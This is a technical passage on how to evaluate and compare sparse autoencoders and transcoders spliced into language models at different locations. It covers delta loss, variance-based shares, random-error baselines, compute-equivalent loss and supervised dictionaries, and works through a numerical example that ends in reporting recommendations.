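*ReSAE* measures these interactions in Pythia-1.4B by replacing the residual stream at layers 0, 6, 12 and 18 together. For layer 12, the procedure fits a linear map from the stream at layer 6, using 500,000 tokens, and trains an SAE (called a ReSAE) on the remainder:

$$r^{(12)} = h^{(12)} - \big(A\,h^{(6)} + c\big).$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the stream at layer $\ell$. To rebuild the full stream, the method applies the same map to the reconstruction from layer 6 and adds the SAE's output:

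$$\hat h^{(12)} = A\,\hat h^{(6)} + c + \hat r^{(12)}.$$

An ordinary SAE at layer 12 describes the whole stream again, including everything that has been there since layer 6. A ReSAE mostly describes what the layers in between have changed, so it covers less than a stream SAE but more than a sublayer SAE.

All the dictionaries had 65,536 latents, with 40 to 320 active per token. Ordinary SAEs explained more of the variance in the stream (82.3 to 90.2 percent) than ReSAEs did (78.0 to 86.4 percent). Yet under teacher forcing, where each SAE receives the clean activation, the model predicted text better with ReSAEs at every setting. With 320 active latents, the loss was 2.398 nats, compared with 2.260 for the original model.

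In the more realistic online test, each SAE receives the output of the earlier replacements. Ordinary SAEs did better than ReSAEs in this test with very few active latents, but ReSAEs did better with 160 or 320.

To measure how far the damages are from adding up, *ReSAE* defines the "overinteraction" of a set of layers $S$ as

$$\text{OI}(S) = \Delta L_S - \sum_{\ell \in S} \Delta L_{\ell},$$

the joint delta loss minus the sum of the separate ones. For ordinary SAEs it was strongly negative, especially with few active latents. For ReSAEs with at least 80 active latents it was much closer to zero.

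A negative value means that replacing the layers together does less damage than the sum of the damage from replacing each one separately. Ordinary stream SAEs compress much of the same information four times, so their losses should overlap somewhat. But the value doesn't measure quality. With 160 or 320 active latents, ordinary SAEs do more joint damage than ReSAEs, and the sum of the ordinary SAEs' separate damages is even higher. ReSAEs must therefore also do less total damage when they replace one layer at a time, so better composition can't be their only advantage.

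The budgets in this experiment were also unequal. At the highest setting, a ReSAE reconstruction at layer 18 combines up to 1,280 latents per token from all four dictionaries, while an ordinary SAE uses 320. This difference matters most under teacher forcing, which replaces the stream at every token of layer 18 with a reconstruction of the clean activation. Because the stream is a bottleneck, this overwrites the effects of the earlier replacements, and the final loss depends only on the last reconstruction. But a larger budget should also raise the explained variance, so it doesn't explain why the less accurate reconstruction does less harm.

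The experiment on Gemma 2 9B replaced four, five or seven layers, the last of which was always layer 26, and used 160 active latents per layer. In the online test, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.743 to 1.093 nats and ordinary SAEs raised it by 1.591 to 2.371 nats. Under teacher forcing, ReSAEs raised the loss by 0.026 to 0.058 nats, so altered inputs made the increase at least twelve times as large.

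If the errors from sublayer SAEs compound in the same way, replacing all 42 outputs in Gemma-7B would raise the loss by much more than 0.57 nats. *ReSAE* doesn't test this, because it replaces only residual streams.

### Replacing the computation with a transcoder

Two replacements can also differ in coverage at a single location. An SAE at the MLP output needs the original MLP to compute $m$ first. A transcoder predicts $m$ from the MLP's input, so the original MLP doesn't need to run. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, gave the first detailed evaluation of transcoders. Theirs have the same structure as an SAE but are trained to match the MLP's output instead of their own input.

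If an SAE and a transcoder have the same delta loss, the transcoder explains more of the model. The SAE approximates the MLP's output with a few dictionary entries but is given that output to begin with, whereas the transcoder has to compute it from the MLP's input using a sparse network.

Suppose, for example, that an MLP adds two numbers and writes a particular vector whenever the sum is 5. An SAE at the output needs only one latent for this vector, since the MLP has already done the addition. A transcoder needs more than one. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circuit Tracing* that a transcoder latent that is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A latent's input, before the threshold, is a sum of one term for each number, so the inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 have the same total as the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If both correct cases exceed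 the threshold, at least one of the wrong cases must exceed it too.

Transcoders also make it possible to describe connections between latents that hold for every text. When an earlier latent acts directly on a later one at the same token, its contribution is

$$z_i \,\big(d_i \cdot e_j\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the earlier latent's activation, $d_i$ is the vector it writes and $e_j$ is the vector that the later latent reads. Only $z_i$ depends on the text. Between SAEs on either side of an MLP, the connection runs through the MLP itself, whose response changes with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a latent for Polish surnames that activates a later latent in one text. With SAEs, that result doesn't show whether the same happens in other texts.

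This extra coverage seems to do little harm to performance. In GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, Dunefsky and colleagues found that transcoders did as well as MLP-output SAEs or better at a given L0, and the gap seemed to widen in the larger models. But they tuned the learning rate only on transcoders, which may have put the SAEs at a disadvantage.

In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) used a newer kind of SAE and got a less favourable result for plain transcoders. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear function of the input, $W_{\text{skip}}\,x$, to the output. With 32 active latents, a plain transcoder can respond to small changes in its input along at most 32 directions, whereas an MLP responds along many more. The linear term lets the skip transcoder respond along the other directions too. The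 table shows how much each replacement raised the cross-entropy loss.

| Model (active latents) | MLP-output SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M (32) | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M (64) | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M (32) | 0.49% | not reported | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B (32) | 1.50% | not reported | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B (32) | 1.60% | not reported | 0.53% |

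The skip transcoder does the least damage in every row, and in Gemma 2 2B it does a third as much as the SAE. The plain transcoder does worse with 64 active latents than with 32, although more latents should help. Small differences in that column may therefore be due to chance in training. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) concludes from these results that transcoders sometimes reconstruct poorly and that the skip connection fixes this.

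The improvement requires a linear map that L0 doesn't count. In Gemma 2 2B, this map, $W_{\text{skip}}$, has about 5.3 million entries, all used on every token. Paulo and colleagues leave its interpretation to future work, so part of what a skip transcoder covers is unexplained. Measuring the loss with the linear map alone would show how much the latents contribute.

Paulo and colleagues note that adding the identity matrix to the skip connection turns a skip transcoder into a "residual stream transcoder". Ignoring the normalisation of the MLP's input, this version predicts $r_{\text{out}}$ as $r_{\text{mid}}$ plus the predicted MLP output. Its coverage is the same, but with the earlier variances of 100 for the stream and 4 for the MLP output, an FVU of 0.2 becomes 0.008. The spliced model and its delta loss don't change, so relabelling the transcoder shouldn't count as explaining the stream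 better.

### Replacement models with error terms

Ameisen and colleagues extended coverage to every MLP in a model. Their cross-layer transcoder has latents that read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'},$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ contains the latents that read from layer $\ell'$. Substituting these predictions for all the MLPs gives a replacement model, in which attention still runs as usual.

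In an 18-layer research model, a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million latents had an average normalised error of about 11.5 percent and an L0 of 88. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a version with 30 million latents had an error of 21.7 percent and an L0 of 235. When the transcoder replaced every MLP in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in only half of the tests. Ameisen and colleagues restricted these tests to tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80 percent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Even so, an error that does little damage at one MLP output can change many predictions when every MLP has a similar error.

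To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. It adds each reconstruction error back in, which restores the original MLP outputs, as Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains. It also fixes the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, so delta loss is zero however poor the transcoder is.

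We have to judge a local replacement by how much depends on its error terms. Ameisen and colleagues draw a graph of how the prompt's tokens, the latents and the errors influence one another and the prediction. Their completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that doesn't come from errors. Their replacement score is the share of the influence on the prediction that traces back to the prompt's tokens. The cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Separate transcoders for each layer, with the same total number of latents, scored 0.78 and 0.37.

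Cross-layer transcoders seem to get higher replacement scores than separate transcoders mainly because their explanations have fewer steps. The average path from the prompt to the prediction has 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones. If errors supply 20 percent of the input at each step with cross-layer transcoders, the share that reaches back to the prompt is $0.80^{2.3}$, or about 0.60. If errors supply 22 percent with separate transcoders, the share is $0.78^{3.7}$, or about 0.40. Both estimates are close to the measured scores.

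Shorter explanations may be wrong, however. For a prompt asking for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders show a chain of seven Copenhagen latents across successive layers, while the cross-layer version merges them into latents at layer 1. If the original model strengthens the signal step by step, the merged graph leaves out those steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model whose true computation is known. The cross-layer transcoders rewrote multi-step computations as sums of single steps, and the usual sparsity penalties favored this. As with end-to-end SAEs, good predictions don't guarantee that the replacement computes them the way the original model does.

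Coverage also varies between prompts. One request for malware was written with mixed-up capital letters and scrambled words. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were errors, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from. The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they can't explain behaviour that depends on where the model attends, such as choosing between lettered answers.

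### Removing the errors of sublayers and of the stream

Error terms also allow a more direct comparison of locations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. They treated each latent and each reconstruction error as a node and looked for circuits, small sets of nodes that account for a particular behaviour, in this case choosing a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

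They measured a circuit $C$ by its faithfulness,

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the model's preference for one verb form over the other, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node set to its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit alone reproduces the full model's preference.

Marks and colleagues then removed error nodes from the circuits. Removing all the attention and MLP errors did moderate harm, but removing the residual-stream errors as well severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be.

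This is evidence that stream errors matter more than even the combined errors of many sublayers, which comparing one stream SAE with one MLP SAE can't show. However, the coverage is still unequal. The harsher condition removes stream errors at several layers, so the same information passes through several lossy reconstructions, and it also removes the sublayer errors. A fairer test would compare removing the stream error at one layer with removing all the sublayer errors before it. The result also covers only one grammatical choice in a very small model.

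### Circuits made of neurons

Circuits of SAE latents looked far more compact than circuits of neurons. In Pythia-70M, an SAE circuit with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the performance on verb agreement, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. Marks and colleagues caution that this comparison isn't fair when the circuits include error nodes, because each error node counts as one node but is a vector with 512 entries.

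Which values count as "neurons" matters even more. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that earlier comparisons used the entries of the MLP output. Their own circuits use the MLP activations, which are the values just before the MLP's last matrix. This change made circuits about 100 times smaller on the same kind of verb-agreement task in Llama 3.1 8B, with a similar reduction in Gemma 2 2B.

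Coverage can't explain the reduction, because everything the MLP writes passes through both its activations $h$ and its output $m = W_{\text{down}}\,h$. The baseline is also the same for both. The map from $h$ to $m$ is linear, so setting $h$ to its average in Llama also sets $m$ to its average, and the denominator of the faithfulness score doesn't change.

Arora and colleagues think the choice of coordinates explains this. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each entry of $h$ separately, so individual entries have their own roles. $W_{\text{down}}$ then mixes the entries, so a single neuron that matters for a task writes a vector with 4,096 entries, most of them non-zero, into Llama's stream. A circuit built from activations needs one node for this neuron, while a circuit built from outputs may need hundreds.

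Arora and colleagues closed the remaining gap with SAEs by scoring nodes with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones when calculating each node's influence. Their circuits reached almost perfect faithfulness with about 200 neurons, which made them about as compact as the SAE circuits. The neurons leave no reconstruction error, whereas the SAE circuits could include error nodes. Neither kind of MLP circuit explains attention, which runs unchanged in both.

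The choice of coordinates also affected which layers seemed important. The highest-scoring entries of the MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers, while the highest-scoring MLP activations were spread much more evenly across the layers.

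## Measures that can be compared across locations

Whether a comparison between locations is fair depends on its purpose, because a measure that suits one purpose can mislead for another. Researchers compare approximations for at least three reasons: to choose a training method at one location, to choose which location to interpret, and to judge how much of a model they have explained.

Delta loss or KL divergence at equal L0 and width is enough to choose a training method, because the location stays the same and nothing needs rescaling. Squared error is a poorer guide, even at a single location. Gao and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest latents, did less damage than other SAEs with the same squared error.

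Choosing where to interpret a model depends on how much an SAE at a location harms the model and whether it captures the information of interest, and these criteria can favour different locations. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares SAEs at layer 31 of OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot from camera images and instructions. With an SAE spliced in, the robot succeeded 83 percent of the time at the MLP output and 67 percent at the residual stream. Setting one of five task-related latents to zero lowered success further, to 75 and 52 percent on average. The researchers still chose the residual stream, because they wanted to study how single latents affect behaviour. The evidence that single latents have a larger effect there is thin, since the effect varied widely among the five latents.

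To judge how much of a model they have explained, researchers need to measure the loss with all the replacements running together and state what those replacements cover. Converting this loss into an amount of training compute, called compute-equivalent loss, can make it easier to interpret.

Two other measures help explain why damage differs between locations. Error as a share of the stream mainly captures the size of the error, and damage relative to a random error captures the effect of its direction.

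### Raw delta loss and KL divergence

Raw damage means the same thing at every location, as long as the model and the text are the same. Measuring it takes only one run of the original model and one run of each spliced model.

An SAE can score well on this measure simply because its location matters little. At layer 13 of Gemma-7B, setting the whole attention output to zero raises the loss by only 0.014 nats. An SAE that always returned zero there would explain nothing, yet it would do less damage than the residual-stream SAE at the same layer, which raises the loss by 0.106 nats.

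Delta loss can also fall without the latents becoming more useful. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, reduced delta loss by 20 to 50 percent by adding the KL divergence to the training objective for only the last 25 million tokens, a few percent of a typical training run. Small trainable adapters gave a similar improvement, but combining the methods gave less than the sum of their gains, which suggests that they all correct the same simple error. On SAEBench's tests of known concepts, some scores rose and others fell. If only one location's SAEs were fine-tuned this way, a twofold difference in damage could come from the training alone.

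Shi and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in models trained on board game moves, where researchers know the state of the board and can check whether an SAE represents it. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than SAEs trained with another method, but represented the board no better. Even at one location, the SAE that recovers the most loss isn't always the best one to interpret.

### Squared error as a share of the stream

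FVU compares an SAE's error with the activations at its own location. To put locations on a common scale, we can instead divide the error by the variance of the stream just after the sublayer's output joins it:

$$\text{share} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e\rVert^2}{V_{\text{after}}} = \text{FVU} \times \frac{V}{V_{\text{after}}}$$

Here $e$ is the error in the vector that the model adds to the stream, $V$ is that vector's variance, and $V_{\text{after}}$ is the variance of the resulting stream. For an SAE on the residual stream, $V$ and $V_{\text{after}}$ are equal, so the share equals the FVU.

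We can compute the measure from activations and their reconstructions alone, without a spliced run. For SAEs that read attention at $z$, we have to pass both $z$ and $\hat z$ through the output matrix $W_O$, and in Gemma 2 also through the normalisation, before taking the difference. The resulting error enters the residual stream at $r_{\text{mid}}$, between the two sublayers, so $V_{\text{after}}$ is the variance of $r_{\text{mid}}$.

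One advantage of the share over FVU is that it doesn't depend on how we describe the replacement. The transcoder's FVU fell from 0.2 to 0.008 when we described it as predicting the stream, but its share is 0.8 percent under both descriptions.

The main weakness is that one dominant direction can inflate $V_{\text{after}}$. Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component accounted for 93 to 94 percent of the stream's variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B, but only 11 percent at the last layer. An error that lies entirely outside that component and equals 1 percent of the total variance is therefore about 15 percent of the remaining variance at layer 12 and 1.1 percent at the last layer. Errors with the same share of total variance can thus be serious at one layer and negligible at another.

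Leaving out the first token sometimes solves this problem, as it does in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen-2.5-7B, however, the first principal component still accounts for 99.7 percent of the variance without that token. It is safer to calculate the share twice, once with the component and once after removing it from both the error and the stream.

The share also depends on depth. Because sublayer outputs in Llama 3.1 70B shrink relative to the stream around the middle of the model, an MLP SAE with the same FVU has a smaller share in most later layers, although those layers matter just as much for the predictions. (The ratios that Csordás and colleagues measured aren't directly comparable with the share, because they use lengths instead of variances and divide by the stream before the addition.)

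### Damage relative to a random error

Another measure divides the damage from an SAE's error by the damage from a random error of the same length at the same location. Because the two errors are equally long, the ratio shows whether the SAE's errors point in unusually harmful directions. It doesn't show which location has more damage, because an SAE with a ratio of 1 can still do severe damage if its errors are large.

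The result depends heavily on which random errors we compare against. SAE errors looked unusually harmful next to Gurnee's errors in uniformly random directions, but much less so next to Lee and Heimersheim's covariance-matched errors.

Errors in uniformly random directions are useful for comparing SAEs across locations, while covariance-matched random errors are better for testing whether an SAE's errors are worse than expected at its own location. The residual stream and the MLP output share a damage function, so in the quadratic approximation, an error in a uniformly random direction does the same average damage per unit of squared error at both. Dividing by this common baseline preserves the difference in sensitivity between the two SAEs. Dividing by a covariance-matched baseline removes part of that difference, because stream activations and MLP outputs vary in different directions.

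When Lee and Heimersheim rescaled the error vectors of ordinary SAEs to the same length, the errors from SAEs with a lower L0 did more damage. A difference in damage between a sparse stream SAE and a denser MLP SAE could therefore come from L0 rather than from their locations.

This measure takes more compute than delta loss because it needs many random draws. It is also unreliable for very small errors. If both the SAE's error and the random error lie on a plateau, where the model barely responds, the ratio is one near-zero number divided by another.

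### Compute-equivalent loss

A rise in loss of 0.2 nats is hard to interpret, partly because the same rise can represent very different amounts of progress in small and large models. Compute-equivalent loss asks how much compute it would take to train a smaller model with the same loss as the spliced one. If $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$, and the original model used $C_0$, the measure is the fraction $c$ for which

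$$L(c\,C_0) = L_{\text{SAE}}.$$

To calculate it, researchers train or obtain several models that differ mainly in compute, fit a curve to their losses, and find the point on the curve that matches the spliced model's loss. All the losses must be measured on the same text.

In the best-known result, from 2024, splicing Gao and colleagues' SAE into GPT-4 five-sixths of the way through the model raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's compute. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) repeats this figure to illustrate how much SAEs degrade performance. The figure comes from one SAE on a model that is now old, so it shouldn't be used as a general estimate for SAEs.

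When Leo Gao proposed the measure in the discussion of Gated SAEs, one of Arthur Conmy's two objections was that it would take extra compute, because the calculation requires information about smaller models as well as the SAE. Gao replied that smaller models take little compute by comparison and that many model families already include them. Neel Nanda liked the measure but thought it would be hard to fit the curve precisely enough.

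Conmy also objected that the measure doesn't transfer well between locations, but retracted the objection after Gao replied that this is true of any measure based on reconstruction.

The retraction seems right. On a fixed text, a higher loss always corresponds to less compute, so compute-equivalent loss ranks locations exactly as delta loss does. It is no less fair than delta loss, but it can't correct for differences in importance between locations either. Conmy suggested rescaling the figure for each location, which could correct for them, but this requires an ablation baseline and so brings back the problems of the loss-recovered score.

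Two models with the same loss can also have different abilities. A large model with an SAE spliced in might still reproduce rare facts that a smaller model with the same loss never learned, but mispredict common words that the smaller model would get right.

### Comparison with a supervised dictionary

None of the measures so far tests whether an SAE captures a particular piece of information. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) tests this by comparing SAEs with dictionaries built using knowledge of the task. The task was for GPT-2 small to supply Mary's name in sentences about John giving something to Mary.

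Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. For example, the vector for "the next name is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction adds three of these vectors to the overall average:

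$$\hat a = \mu + u_{\text{next name}} + u_{\text{repeated name}} + u_{\text{order}}$$

Makelov and colleagues measured the model's preference for the correct name over the repeated one as a difference in logits. Their sufficiency score is this difference after splicing, divided by the original difference of about 3.3. They also tested the opposite case by keeping only the average activation and the SAE's error. If the SAE has captured everything relevant to the task, the model should do no better than with the average alone.

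SAEs trained on the task's own sentences did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not. Makelov and colleagues suspect that the task sentences are better training data for this purpose. An SAE can therefore have a low delta loss on general text and still lose information that a particular task needs.

The comparison can also detect SAEs that have learned very little. Makelov and colleagues also used latents to change one attribute, such as a name, and checked whether the model's answer changed accordingly. Gated and TopK SAEs trained on the task came close to the supervised dictionary, while SAEs whose decoder vectors stayed at their random starting values did much worse. Other tests can miss this difference. Shi and colleagues cite SAEs with frozen or nearly frozen random directions that scored 0.87 on a test of how accurately written descriptions of latents predict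 when they are active, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

All of these tests were on groups of attention heads, so they don't compare the residual stream with the MLP output. To extend the method to such a comparison, we can subtract what the model achieves without the location's information:

$$\text{supervised share} = \frac{m_{\text{SAE}} - m_{\text{mean}}}{m_{\text{sup}} - m_{\text{mean}}}$$

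Each $m$ is the model's preference for the right answer, with the SAE, the supervised dictionary or the average activation in place. Without the subtraction, an SAE would score well at any location that the task doesn't use.

If a linear probe can't detect an attribute at a location, the supervised vectors for that attribute shrink to zero as the number of examples grows. When this happens to every attribute, the supervised dictionary returns only the average, and the score becomes meaningless because its denominator approaches zero. This means that this method finds no relevant information at that location, regardless of what the SAE does.

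The main drawback is the human effort needed to identify suitable attributes for each task. Makelov and colleagues found that the choice of attributes was crucial. They could rely on a detailed earlier analysis of this task, but most tasks have no such analysis. Their method also works best on sentences built from a template, so a good score is weak evidence about open-ended text.

### A worked comparison

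Suppose a model has a loss of 2.500 nats on text sampled from the model, so that delta loss and KL divergence are equal on average. We train SAEs with the same L0 and width at three locations in one layer, taking the attention output after $W_O$. The residual stream has a variance of 96 between the two sublayers and 100 after the MLP. All the values are invented, but the damage is roughly the same size as at layer 20 of Gemma-7B.

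| Measurement | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation variance | 100 | 4 | 3 |
| FVU | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Loss after splicing | 2.700 | 2.518 | 2.503 |
| Loss after mean ablation | 7.000 | 2.620 | 2.530 |
| Rise in loss, random error in any direction | 0.0800 | 0.0048 | 0.0024 |
| Rise in loss, covariance-matched random error | 0.160 | 0.012 | 0.003 |
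| Task preference, average activation | 0 | 2.70 | 1.20 |
| Task preference, supervised dictionary | 2.70 | 2.90 | 2.70 |
| Task preference, SAE | 2.16 | 2.80 | 1.65 |

The last three rows come from a separate set of task sentences, on which the original model's preference for the right answer is 3.0.

For the MLP output, the squared error is $0.30 \times 4 = 1.2$, which is 1.2 percent of the stream's variance. The delta loss is 0.018 nats, which is 3.75 times the damage from a random error in any direction and 1.5 times the damage from a covariance-matched one. The supervised share is $(2.80 - 2.70)/(2.90 - 2.70)$, or 50 percent.

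Compute-equivalent loss also needs a curve. Suppose that models in this family follow

$$L = 1.7 + 0.8\,c^{-0.1},$$

where $c$ is the fraction of the original model's compute. Solving for $c$ gives $\big((L-1.7)/0.8\big)^{-10}$. With the stream SAE's loss of 2.700, this is $1.25^{-10}$, or about 11 percent.

| Measure | Residual stream | MLP output | Attention output | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
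| Delta loss or KL divergence (nats) | 0.200 | 0.018 | 0.003 | attention, MLP, stream |
| Error as a share of the stream | 20% | 1.2% | 0.6% | attention, MLP, stream |
| Compute-equivalent loss | 11% | 80% | 96% | attention, MLP, stream |
| Damage relative to a random error in any direction | 2.5 | 3.75 | 1.25 | attention, stream, MLP |
| Damage relative to a covariance-matched error | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.0 | attention, stream, MLP |
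| Loss recovered, mean ablation | 95.6% | 85.0% | 90.0% | stream, attention, MLP |
| Supervised share | 80% | 50% | 30% | stream, MLP, attention |

Delta loss and compute-equivalent loss always agree because one is a function of the other. The share of the stream could have disagreed with them, but it agrees here because the differences in size are so large.

The three-factor identity, $\Delta L = \text{FVU} \times V \times S$, explains why the random-error ratios give a different order. Dividing delta loss by squared error gives a sensitivity $S$ of 0.010 at the stream, 0.015 at the MLP output and 0.005 at the attention output. The gap in damage between the stream and the MLP output is then

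$$\frac{0.200}{0.018} \approx 11 = \underbrace{\frac{0.20}{0.30}}_{\text{FVU}} \times \underbrace{\frac{100}{4}}_{V} \times \underbrace{\frac{0.010}{0.015}}_{S}.$$

The stream SAE is more accurate than the MLP SAE relative to the activations it reconstructs, and each unit of its error does less harm. It does 11 times as much damage only because the stream's variance is 25 times as large. The random-error ratios don't account for the size of the errors, so the MLP SAE ranks last on them.

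The MLP SAE does 6 times as much damage as the attention SAE, which is the product of 1.5 for FVU, 1.33 for variance and 3 for sensitivity. The largest factor, sensitivity, reflects the direction of the errors, so improving the MLP SAE's training objective might reduce much of the gap. This would probably do less to close the gap between the stream and the MLP output, because that gap comes from the stream's size.

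Ranking the locations by supervised share gives the opposite order to ranking them by delta loss. General text rarely requires the information this task depends on, so the attention SAE can lose most of that information and still raise the average loss by only 0.003 nats. The identity also holds on the task sentences, but FVU, variance and sensitivity can have different values on them. The MLP's 50 percent is the least reliable of the three scores, because the supervised dictionary improves on the average activation by only 0.2. If the SAE's result were 0.05 higher, the score would be 75 percent.

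A researcher who wants to disturb the model as little as possible should therefore choose the attention SAE, while one who wants to study this task should choose the stream SAE. These results don't show how much of the model's computation the SAEs explain, because the original layers still compute every activation.

The compute figures are sensitive to the exponent of the fitted curve. Lowering it from 0.1 to 0.08 reduces the stream SAE's figure from 11 to 6 percent, and raising it to 0.12 increases the figure to 16 percent. This supports Nanda's concern about precision, although the order of the locations stays the same.

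Rescaling the compute figure adds another problem, because there is more than one way to do it. If we divide the compute lost with the SAE by the compute lost under mean ablation and subtract the result from one, the stream scores 11 percent, the MLP output 74 and the attention output 88. If we use the logarithm of compute instead, the scores are 88, 84 and 90 percent, which puts the stream above the MLP output. The logarithmic version also relies on equating the mean-ablated stream with a model trained with about six billionths of the original compute, so little that no fitted curve is trustworthy there.

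### What to report

The following procedure is our inference from the evidence, not an established standard.

1. State the exact reading point, including whether it comes before or after $W_O$ and any output normalisation. Measure errors in the model's original units, even if the SAE was trained on rescaled activations. For one GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the first principal component was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times after normalising each token.

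2. Report L0, width, the number of working latents and the training objective, and compare SAEs at several matched values of L0. Low L0 alone proves little. As Gao and colleagues point out, an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active latent and still reveal no structure.

3. List the token positions excluded from training, from the variance and FVU, from splicing, and from the average loss. These can be four different sets. Give the first principal component's share of the variance on the tokens that remain.

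4. Publish the original, spliced and ablated losses, the KL divergence, and the formula for every derived score. He and colleagues report a "delta LM loss" for Qwen3 without a formula, so readers can't tell whether its unusual order of locations reflects the model or the normalisation.

5. Use at least two baselines. Mean ablation shows how much the location's information matters, and a covariance-matched random error shows whether the SAE's errors are unusually harmful. Calculate the mean on separate text. For claims about a particular task, add a supervised dictionary where one is feasible.

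6. Estimate the uncertainty by repeating the evaluation on different samples of text and training SAEs from several random starting points. Test several layers too, since He and colleagues found that recovery at the stream and the MLP output dropped sharply in layers 2 to 4 of Qwen3-1.7B and then improved. Shi and colleagues cite a rule from a 2026 audit of SAEBench by Chanin: two scores from single runs differ reliably only if the gap is at least 3.93 times the standard deviation between repeated evaluations. If that standard deviation were 0.001 nats, the gap of 0.0018 nats between the two attention SAEs at layer 13 of Gemma-7B would be too small to rank them, while the gap of about 0.1 nats between the stream and attention SAEs there would be far above the threshold.
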